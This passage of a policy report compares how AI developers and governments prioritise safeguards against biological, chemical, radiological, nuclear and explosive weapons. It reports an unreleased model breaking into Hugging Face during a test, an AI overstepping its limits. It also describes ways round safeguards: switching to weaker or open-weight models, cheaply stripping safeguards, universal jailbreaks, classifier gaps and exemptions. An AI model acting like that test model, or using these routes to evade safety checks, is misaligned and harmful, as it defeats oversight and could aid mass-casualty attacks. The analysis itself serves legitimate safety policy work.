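where p is the chance that the pathogen attempt would succeed and D is the number it would kill, s is the share of blocked attackers who switch, q is the chance that the other attack succeeds, and B is the number it would kill. In the example, p is 0.0001 and s is 1. If only half the blocked attackers switched, the saving would rise to 995. Even if every one of them carried out five bombings in the time a virus would have taken, it would still be 950.

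With the same bomb, the switch increases expected deaths if the pathogen attempt had less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. An angry loner of the kind Mauroni describes may well fall below that threshold. Such a person hurts nobody while failing to grow a virus, and a refusal that turns them to bombs could make them more dangerous. This is one of the better arguments for protecting against several weapons at once, though refusing to help with bombs will achieve little if the instructions are easy to find elsewhere.

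An attacker can also get around safeguards by keeping the same weapon and switching to another AI model. There is direct evidence of this. The platform that Anthropic banned over the chikungunya research sent later biological requests to other companies' models, and the bird flu researcher used weaker versions of Claude that lacked the stricter classifiers. An attacker can also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that a RAND team found removing such models' safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". Displacement to other models should therefore concern a developer more than displacement to other weapons.

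Displacement can also make things worse if a developer protects against the less deadly weapons first. In the example, stopping a bomber prevents ten expected deaths. If one in 100 blocked bombers turned to a pathogen instead, with the same one-in-10,000 chance of success, that would add ten expected deaths per blocked bomber and cancel the benefit. Few bombers are likely to have the patience to learn virology. Still, a developer has good reason to put its pathogen safeguards in place before it makes bombs harder to build.

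The political scientist Robert Powell analysed in 2007 how a defender with a limited budget should protect several targets from an attacker who can choose among them. In his model, the defender spends first on the target from which the attacker would gain the most. Once that target is no more attractive than the next, the defender divides further spending between them so that they stay equally attractive. Targets that are still less attractive than these when the budget runs out get nothing.

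The same reasoning can apply to weapons. Suppose an attacker's expected gain is ten from a pathogen, six from a chemical weapon and four from a bomb, and each unit of defence lowers one of these by one. The defender should spend the first four units on pathogens, which lowers their value to six, and split the next four equally between pathogens and chemical weapons. All three weapons then have a value of four, and bombs should get a share of any further units. In this example, the defender should concentrate on pathogens if the budget is small and cover more weapons as it grows.

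This model assumes that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. Many terrorists want attention or a political concession and would gain nothing from a pandemic that killed their own supporters. If they value bombs most, the order of spending changes. A developer that wants to minimise deaths also can't simply protect against the weapon attackers prefer, because that weapon may kill far fewer people than another would.

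In a paper also published in 2007, Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson considered a defender who does not know the attacker's preferences. They showed that the defender can sometimes do best by leaving one target undefended, and even by refusing free protection for it, because an easy target draws attackers away from more valuable ones. An AI developer following this strategy would let its chatbot help bombers in the hope that fewer of them would try to make a virus. The duty not to assist killing rules this out, and the developer could hardly defend the choice to a bomb's victims. The strategy would also require precise knowledge of attackers' preferences, which no company has.

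Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson also found that a defender does better to make its allocation public than to keep it secret, because an attacker who doesn't know that a target is well protected has no reason to avoid it. But AI developers are also concerned that details of their threat models could give people ideas for attacks. They can resolve much of this conflict by publicising that strong safeguards exist without explaining which steps of an attack they consider most important.

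Powell's paper also covers defences that protect every target at once, such as border controls and intelligence. These are especially useful against an attacker who switches targets, because switching gains the attacker nothing. Account monitoring and identity checks similarly protect against every type of weapon at once, at least among people who use a company's own service. RAND (2026) adds that different attackers call for different defences. Cutting off information and materials may stop an individual with few resources, whereas a state programme is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

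No study has measured how often people switch weapons after an AI model refuses to help them. Research on hijackings and embassies shows that terrorists adapt, but not how readily they would switch from a virus to a bomb. Blocking a capable attacker would usually still help even if they switched, since the next weapon would probably kill far fewer people.

### Whether smaller plots warn of larger ones

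Aum Shinrikyo, the group with the best-documented chemical and biological programmes, mostly pursued biological weapons before chemical ones. Hersman and Nelson's suggestion that a chemical or explosive plot may be a rehearsal for a biological one implies the opposite order. The cult began in 1990 with botulinum toxin, which members sprayed from vehicles around Tokyo without any known victims. In 1993 it tried anthrax but used a vaccine strain, and its chemists began making sarin the same year. It used sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

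The cult worked on several kinds of weapon at the same time, not just one after another. Members travelled to Zaire in 1992, apparently hoping to obtain Ebola, and the cult also bought or tried to make conventional arms. Five days before the subway attack, members left briefcases at a Tokyo station that were designed to spray botulinum toxin, again without effect. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They describe chemical and biological programmes that ran in parallel, with the chemical one far more successful.

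Aum's history gives some support to the idea that interest in one weapon of mass killing is a sign of interest in others, but not to the idea that chemical work comes first. Someone who had noticed the cult's biological work in 1990 would have had several years' warning of its sarin attacks. On this evidence, monitoring for pathogens could help protect against chemical weapons at least as much as monitoring for chemical weapons could help protect against pathogens.

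Al-Qaida fits the proposed order better, because it carried out bombings before its leaders discussed chemical and biological weapons in 1999. But so many groups use bombs that a bombing is very weak evidence of a later interest in biology. START's databases contain more than 95,000 bombings and 28 biological cases. Even if a different bombing had come before each biological case, fewer than one bombing in 3,000 would have been followed by one. An unusual chemical plot may be more informative, since chemical plots are much rarer, but there are too few cases to measure how much more.

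A bomb plot is worth stopping for its own sake, so the case for watching every category doesn't depend on its value as rehearsal. Extending monitoring also takes fairly little work. Suppose a million people use a service and ten of them are planning attacks. Monitoring that catches all ten and wrongly flags one user in 1,000 would produce about 1,010 alerts. At ten minutes each, an initial review would take roughly 170 hours, about a month of one person's work. Serious cases would take longer, but the total work would still be small compared with Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial.

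About 99% of those alerts would concern innocent people, so reviewers need more than a single message to judge them. Anthropic uses slower monitoring systems alongside its real-time classifiers. The slower systems can be more accurate because they don't have to judge a conversation while the user is waiting, but they can't stop an answer before it appears. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, the company also keeps all traffic for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many requests. This helps with plots of every kind, though it means storing many private conversations.

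Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covered about nine months of activity and ranged from spyware and propaganda to biological research. One team's records can evidently reveal many kinds of misuse. In the biological cases, though, Anthropic's staff could see the requests but not what happened in the laboratories, so the purpose of the research remained unclear.

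The Aum case shows a further limit, because Japanese police did have a warning. By late 1994 they had found chemical traces of sarin production in soil near the cult's compound, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police planned to raid the cult's premises on 22 March, but the cult attacked the subway on 20 March. A warning from an AI company would have helped only if someone had acted on it quickly enough.

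Monitoring also depends on attackers using a service that somebody watches. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that people can run open-weight models on their own hardware, where a company has little insight into what they do. RAND recommends that companies, agencies and governments share warning signs, because a series of requests may look harmless until someone sees them all together. Sharing would help when an attacker moves between hosted services, but not when the attacker runs a model on their own computer.

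Monitoring also cannot replace tests of the models themselves. It can show that someone is asking about radioactive material, but not whether the model's answers would help more than a web search. The Amazon study measured this before release, and the company used the result to decide where to add protection. Without such tests, reviewers have to guess which requests matter, and they may first learn of a dangerous ability when someone is already using it.

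## How AI developers have divided the effort

AI companies don't publish budgets by weapon category. Outsiders don't know what share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety spending goes to pathogens, or how many chemists either company employs. They infer priorities from safety policies, published tests and descriptions of which safeguards run on which models. This evidence shows what a company has promised more clearly than what it has done, since several people may be working on safeguards against a weapon that gets one line in a policy. It does show that OpenAI and Anthropic both put biology first. Both have given reasons, but these don't explain all their decisions.

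### OpenAI goes from four kinds of weapon to two

OpenAI started with the broad grouping. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (18 December 2023), which described how the company would track and protect against catastrophic risks from its models, listed four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN threats. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats therefore shared one rating. CBRN was still a single category in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments for an AI summit in Paris and announced that it would revise the framework.

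The revision appeared on 15 April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning that thousands of people could die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars;
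- net new, meaning that the same attacker could not have done the same harm at the same cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

OpenAI says Meta's framework, published two months earlier, partly informed this list. Meta used most of the same criteria but did not make measurability a separate criterion.

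OpenAI keeps a list of tracked capabilities, which it measures before each major release. It must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that crosses a threshold for any of them. Biological and chemical weapons remained one tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests but sets no threshold. The company still builds safeguards against high-risk requests about making weapons, and tests whether its models refuse them.

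OpenAI explains the move by noting that much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It does not go through the five criteria one by one. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the severity criterion. The physical barriers affect whether a chatbot could plausibly help someone build one, while secrecy affects whether OpenAI can measure that help. Secrecy is the weaker reason for tracking a risk less closely, because being unable to measure a danger doesn't reduce it.

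The explanation doesn't fit radiological weapons well, because a dirty bomb needs no fissile material. OpenAI says only that its nuclear work informs its radiological work, and that it will put nuclear research first because nuclear weapons would do much more harm. It didn't argue that a dirty bomb is unlikely to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, though it could have. Amazon's later study found material uplift only for radiological weapons, which suggests that the decision needed a fuller defence.

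OpenAI still tracks chemical weapons and has committed to building safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons. It explains in a footnote, however, that it gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm. It uses the results of those tests to decide whether a model has reached either of the category's two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

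At the lower threshold, the footnote may lead to chemical safeguards being introduced sooner. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as its first model with High capability in biology and chemistry. Concern about biology was enough for OpenAI to introduce safeguards for both, without waiting for a test of the model's chemical capabilities.

The wording of the Critical threshold is a bigger problem, because OpenAI has promised to halt development of any model that reaches it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The condition about unaided production covers only biological threats, so a model that could run the whole production of a known nerve agent would not meet it. A model that helped an expert invent a new chemical weapon might meet the other condition, but biological tests could easily miss that ability.

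### A framework for the law and a promised rewrite

In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet legal requirements including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It has a wider scope, covering all four CBRN categories. Its definition of severe harm includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the company now has two policies with very different definitions of severe harm.

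OpenAI's priorities stayed the same in the new document, although its lower bar for severity should make less deadly weapons more important. A sarin attack that killed 60 people and gravely injured 300 would fall well short of the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, but it would pass the new document's 50-death bar. A bombing like the one in Oklahoma City would also pass that bar, but explosives are not among the document's risk categories. OpenAI still builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, still tests biology first, and repeats its explanation about nuclear weapons almost word for word. The upper two of the three CBRN risk tiers reuse the High and Critical thresholds, and no tier describes a nuclear or radiological ability.

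OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The announcement followed two events that did not involve CBRN weapons. The company had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

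OpenAI responded to these events with monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs. It now requires this monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. Anthropic's screening for CBRN content adds about 1%. The two systems do different jobs, since OpenAI's monitors what models do during training and Anthropic's checks what users ask for and receive. Still, the difference in cost suggests that work on pathogens may compete for computing power more with work on cybersecurity and on keeping the models themselves under control than with work on chemistry or explosives.

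OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI was still using the labels High and Critical on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, described stricter requirements for training and releasing models, with much of the detail about isolating them from the internet. The biology footnote is therefore presumably still in force.

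Accounts also conflict about what happened to the team that did this work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), it said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

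In both accounts, different people lead the work on different subjects. OpenAI's list of leaders matches its tracked categories and includes nobody for nuclear or radiological weapons. A leader responsible for biology and chemistry can decide how to divide time between those two, but has little reason to ask whether a month of virology testing would be better spent on dirty bombs. Jain is presumably responsible for that comparison.

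### Anthropic narrows its policy and widens its filters

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability. In May 2025 its weapons threshold covered all of CBRN. A model would cross that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection, so as a precaution it introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

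Anthropic described its classifiers as central to these safeguards, but they covered a much narrower range of threats than the threshold did. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. It still concluded that its measures together made the model robust to persistent attempts to misuse its CBRN abilities. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, this conclusion had to rest on other measures, such as trained refusals.

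Anthropic gave no reason in that document for starting with biology. It kept its threat models private to avoid encouraging attempts, and said it had consulted people with extensive experience in biosecurity. Such experts are well qualified to judge which biological threats matter most, but it is less clear that they are the right people to rank those threats against nerve agents or dirty bombs.

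On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, which has two weapons categories, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. The first covers known kinds of weapon in the hands of individuals or small groups with limited resources. The second covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, made by better-resourced teams that might include experts. Anthropic's later system cards call the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

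The company gave three main reasons for the new version: its old thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards it had envisaged for future models might be impossible for one company alone. The announcement does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons or explain why the policy left them out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, comes closer to an explanation. The company says it concentrates on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks and deals with any further legal requirements in separate documents. It chooses among threats partly by expected damage, sometimes using rough estimates and sometimes judging informally. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others and whether a threat would give little warning. These are sensible criteria for choosing between weapons, but outsiders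 can't check the company's conclusions without its estimates.

Anthropic gives priority "for the time being" to biological threats with pandemic potential, because an attack could do so much damage that the expected harm would be substantial even if few people tried. It also thinks AI could remove the shortages of knowledge and skill that hold such attackers back. A chemical attacker, by contrast, would probably need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic harm, and the authorities might detect them before the harm reached that scale. This is a good reason to rank chemical weapons lower as a source of catastrophe, and it could apply to conventional bombs too. But it doesn't justify neglecting a single attack that kills 50 people, because that attack would be over before anyone could act on the warning it gave.

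The testing closely follows this ranking. The report summarises questioning by biosecurity specialists, two long virology tasks, a virology question set, four question sets on laboratory biology, and a trial in which people planned an attack. Anthropic presents these tests as measures of chemical and biological ability, but none is dedicated to chemical weapons.

Anthropic also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the classifiers on many questions. The hackers must use it to get answers to eight harmful biology questions. An average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025, so a good deal of outside effort goes into testing the protection against biological weapons alone.

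The classifiers now cover all four CBRN categories and high-yield explosives. Press reports in early 2026 described an Anthropic job advertisement for a specialist in chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The advertisement suggests that the company wanted more expertise outside biology, though one post doesn't show how a whole team divides its time.

Anthropic thus narrowed its policy while broadening its filters. This makes sense if extending a filter takes fairly little effort and testing a model thoroughly for another weapon takes a lot. Someone who read only the policy would underestimate how many weapons Anthropic's safeguards cover.

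### Gaps in the protection against pathogens

A company that puts biology first may still leave gaps in its biological safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had not run on traffic from contractors for eleven months. The added risk was probably modest, because contractors are far fewer than the public and the company knows who they are. But the gap would not have shown up in a policy document or a model's test scores. Finding and closing such gaps may reduce the risk with less effort than more virology tests would.

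Anthropic also deliberately exempts some vetted users from the classifiers because their legitimate work requires it. In February 2026, according to Anthropic, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic didn't require classifiers for people using Claude on classified US government networks either. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, rather than to everyone. The exemptions allow useful research, but they remove a safeguard from some of the people best able to use dangerous advice, so they depend heavily on good vetting.

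Weaker models are another deliberate exception. In February 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 under its baseline protections, which do not include the stricter classifiers, because it judged that these models could do little to increase catastrophic risk even if an attacker had full access to them. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September threat report turned to these two models. Anthropic estimated that they gave only limited help, which is consistent with its earlier judgement.

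Anthropic has given monitoring lower priority than its first plans suggested. In May 2025 the company described offline monitoring, which reviews conversations afterward, as an important backstop. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" the method because the results had not been actionable enough. Anthropic's difficulty using its own system weakens the hope that monitoring can protect against every weapon with little effort. Its later decision to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days may mean it has changed its mind.

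Anthropic also does not require its ASL-3 safeguards to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, a small number of groups with state-level resources, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that hold its models. The company says stopping these attackers would take more investment in security than it has managed so far. Its safeguards for known weapons therefore focus on individuals and small groups as well as on biology, which supports part of Hersman and Nelson's complaint that state threats are neglected.

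### Other developers

The table compares the policies of six companies. The entries for Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI describe the 2025 versions, and later ones may differ.

| Company and policy date | Weapons covered | How the threshold works | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological for research only | High for help to novices with known weapons; Critical for new threats or unaided production | Mainly biological |
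| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological | One level for known weapons, another for novel ones | Biological |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological | Moderate, high or critical, by how far a model would enable a defined attack | Ten for Code World Model, one with chemistry in its name |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | All CBRN, as one category | One level, for help to attackers with low to medium resources | Summary CBRN findings for Gemini models |
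| Microsoft, February 2025 | All CBRN, as one category | Four levels, from low to critical | A promise to publish evaluations and a risk rating |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, with most detail on chemical and biological | The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests | Three biology question sets and one chemistry set for Grok 4 |

Google DeepMind and Microsoft name more weapons than OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but readers can't tell from a single CBRN category how much testing each weapon gets. A company could meet such a policy with several virology tests and a few questions about the other weapons. None of the six policies sets a separate threshold for conventional explosives. Companies have handled those through general usage rules, trained refusals and, in Anthropic's case, classifiers.

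Developers also use similar labels for different thresholds. Meta's framework uses CB1 for the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 for high-impact biological weapons. Anthropic uses CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model could therefore reach Meta's CB2 without reaching Anthropic's CB-2, for example if it helped a skilled person make a known but very deadly pathogen.

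The companies also disagree about how much harm a threat must be able to cause before their main policy covers it. xAI's 2025 framework concentrates on attacks that could kill more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A chemical attack that killed 200 people could therefore be a central concern for xAI but fall below OpenAI's threshold. xAI's threshold is also unusual because it is based on whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than on what the model could do. A very capable model can pass if it refuses reliably, but it could become dangerous once someone found a way around the refusals.

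### How far stated criteria explain the decisions

Severity explains fairly well why OpenAI and Anthropic prioritize biology over chemistry, since both cite it and have acted on it. But OpenAI must have considered other factors too, because ranking weapons by severity alone would not lead it to track nuclear weapons less closely than chemical ones. Its priorities also stayed the same when it lowered its threshold from thousands of casualties to 50 deaths.

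The supply of tests is one influence on which threats developers prioritise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which summarises the April 2025 changes, calls the tracked categories "established areas where we have mature evaluations". Biology had such evaluations partly because outside organisations had built them. Anthropic, for example, uses questions from SecureBio and the research organisation FutureHouse. The companies' priorities therefore partly reflect what these organisations chose to work on.

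Making measurability a criterion for tracking can reinforce the pattern, because a weapon without good tests doesn't qualify, and companies then have less reason to fund tests for it. OpenAI's research categories are meant to prevent this, since the company promises to develop rigorous evaluations for them. But the promise has no deadline, and OpenAI can start selling a model before keeping it.

Frequent releases also give developers a reason to focus on biology. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and uses laboratory studies and expert questioning only when its safety advisers want more evidence. Automated tests already exist in biology, so a team can rerun them quickly on each new model. A team that wanted comparable results for explosives would first have to write the questions and find people to check the answers.

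Classified information makes it harder to test AI models for nuclear risks, but it doesn't fully explain the companies' choices. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models, and Anthropic supplies Claude on Secret and Top Secret networks. Anthropic could therefore have had its models tested for nuclear risks without holding the secrets itself, yet it left nuclear weapons out of its 2026 policy. It may have thought that controls on nuclear material already prevented most of the risk, or that a public policy shouldn't depend on results the company can't publish, but it hasn't said which.

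So far, the law has more clearly broadened the range of threats in the companies' documents than the range they test for. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for its legal duties, as did Anthropic with its *Frontier Compliance Framework*. Separate documents make it easier for a company to keep its own priorities while meeting wider requirements, but harder for outsiders to tell whether the company does any serious work on a category that appears only in the legal document.

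A company's safeguards against pathogens depend partly on what its rivals do, and competition could also affect its priorities. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements in a tracked category if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm the facts first, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

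Cost has the clearest effect on which tests a company runs. In its planning trial, Anthropic set the level of concern at 2.8 times the score of participants who had only the internet. Opus 4 reached 2.53 times that score and Sonnet 4 reached 1.70 times. Anthropic still gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards because other evidence left the company unsure. It has since applied those safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4 and reserved the expensive trials for weaker models, whose safeguards could depend on the results.

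This is a sensible way to save money, because a test is most useful when its result could change a decision. But it leaves the evidence on the strongest models out of date. The February 2026 report used the Opus 4 trial as evidence about Opus 4.6. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

The same reasoning could favour a thorough chemical test. Another biological trial of a leading Claude model is unlikely to change its protection against known weapons, because Anthropic would apply the strict safeguards whatever the result. A first chemical trial could show whether the chemical filter is too weak or needlessly strict. Amazon's radiological result had a similar effect. But a biological trial of experienced teams working on novel weapons could be just as useful, because Anthropic says it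 is still very uncertain about that threat.

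## How governments, laws and funders have divided the effort

Laws and international commitments on AI usually list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without ranking them. The government institutes that test AI models cover fewer weapons, and private funders have favoured biology. A legislature can easily add a weapon to a definition, but testing models for it takes specialists, who in some fields need security clearances.

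### What the official texts name

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet them. Developers who follow it must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The CBRN entry covers "attacks or accidents", including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and increasing the impact of an attack. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Each developer sets its own risk tiers and must justify them.

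The entry leaves out explosives, but other parts of the Code may still cover them. Developers must also look for risks outside the four, and the capabilities they should consider include CBRN and "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". The Code's incident-reporting rules are broader and apply whatever the weapon. A developer that learns its model was involved in someone's death must normally tell the EU's AI Office within ten days. It could therefore have to report a chatbot's part in a bombing that killed one person, even if it had never tested the model on explosives.

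The Code allows developers to put more work into some weapons than others. One of the principles that introduce the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with these risks, is that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. The features that help mark a risk as systemic include speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm. A pandemic pathogen has all of these, so a developer could cite them to justify testing virology in more depth than chemistry.

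The rules on staff leave similar room for interpretation. Evaluators need expertise relevant to the risk, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. Because CBRN counts as one risk, a developer might argue that a team of virologists is qualified to test for all CBRN threats. That would be a poor reading, since the code asks for "relevant domain knowledge", but the text does not require a chemist. Developers must normally also bring in outside evaluators, unless an early search finds nobody qualified. This exception is more likely to apply in fields with few specialists.

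California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, lead to death or serious injury for "more than 50 people" or to property damage above $1 billion (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). One way a model can cause such harm is by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing any of the four CBRN weapons. The law's introductory findings are narrower, mentioning hacking, biological attacks and loss of control but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

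The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The law prohibits developers from publishing false statements about their frameworks, but it would allow a developer to spend 95% of its testing budget on viruses.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) refers to "more than fifty people" and names the same four kinds of weapon. Its findings mention catastrophic risks without singling out biology. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and puts a new office within its financial services department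 in charge. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The international commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are looser. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", but they did not name any weapons or give any numbers. Under the commitments, thresholds should align with international agreements that the companies' home governments have joined. This gives some indirect support to covering chemical and biological weapons, since treaties ban both. The companies also promised "sufficient resources" for the work but did not say how to divide them.

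According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 nations made a more specific commitment at the same summit. They agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping non-state attackers with biological or chemical weapons. Because of that focus, their statement left out nuclear weapons and the state programmes that worry Hersman and Nelson.

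The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) names all five CBRNe categories, including explosives, in a passage on evaluating advanced models. The Institute for Law & AI responded that giving the government the staff, expertise and legal powers to guard against these threats should be a bipartisan priority. Biology is the only weapon field for which the plan also has a dedicated programme of physical safeguards. The part on international policy and security ends with a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity", and no other weapon has its own heading there. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomes both the model evaluations and the plan's provisions on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

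| Text | Weapons named | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN | None; developers set risk tiers |
| California's law, September 2025 | CBRN | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| New York's law, as revised in 2026 | CBRN | The same as California's |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | None | None; companies define intolerable risk |
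| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological | None; countries agreed to work on thresholds |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CBRNE | None |

### What a threshold of 50 people brings in

The casualty threshold determines whether the worst chemical attack by terrorists would count as a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and, by the usual medical counts, left roughly 50 more severely or critically ill. A similar attack would narrowly pass the California law's threshold if deaths and serious injuries are counted together, as the law's wording suggests. It would fall far short of the threshold in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

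Both states started with a higher threshold. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft threshold of more than 100 people, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that New York's original bill required at least 100. An attack like Tokyo's would probably have fallen below either figure. Lowering the threshold to 50 therefore made a difference for chemical weapons but almost none for pandemics, which would exceed any of these numbers.

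The table applies the thresholds to past attacks. None of these attacks involved AI, so the table shows only whether an attack of the same size would meet the thresholds.

| Attack | Approximate harm | More than 50 people | Thousands of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 others ill | No | No |
| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | 751 ill, 45 of them in hospital | Probably not | No |
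| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | 14 dead, about 50 severely ill | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Oklahoma City bomb, 1995 | 168 dead | Yes, but explosives are not listed | No |
| Halabja, 1988 | Up to 5,000 dead | Yes | Yes |

Even the lower threshold excludes most recorded CBRN attacks and attempts. Those that Binder counted killed an average of about two people each. Deaths from separate attacks are also not combined, so someone who used a chatbot to plan ten poisonings that each killed ten people would kill 100 without any single incident passing the threshold.

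The alternative test of $1 billion in damage matters most for radiological weapons. A dirty bomb might kill only a few people but make part of a city centre unusable until crews had cleaned it. Some non-transmissible biological agents can do the same. Decontaminating offices and postal centres after the anthrax letters cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A threshold based on deaths alone would give much less weight to both kinds of weapon.

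The two state laws do not list explosives among the weapons they cover, so a bombing by a person who used a chatbot's advice would not count, even if it killed 168 people. The laws do cover a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder if a person had done it, so a bombing that an AI system carried out largely by itself could count. Of these two kinds of bombing, only the kind carried out by a person with a chatbot's help has happened.

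Another exception affects the weapons unevenly. Harm doesn't count as catastrophic risk if it comes from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the baseline in an uplift study. The exception probably covers much of what a model could say about simple bombs and industrial chemicals. Whether it covers a model that combines scattered facts and then helps someone work out why an experiment failed is less clear, because California's wording mentions information but not advice of that kind.

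California's threshold may also be hard to adjust. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review several definitions every year, including which models and developers the law covers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. If evidence showed that AI was making small chemical attacks much more common, the legislature would have to change the threshold.

### What government institutes test

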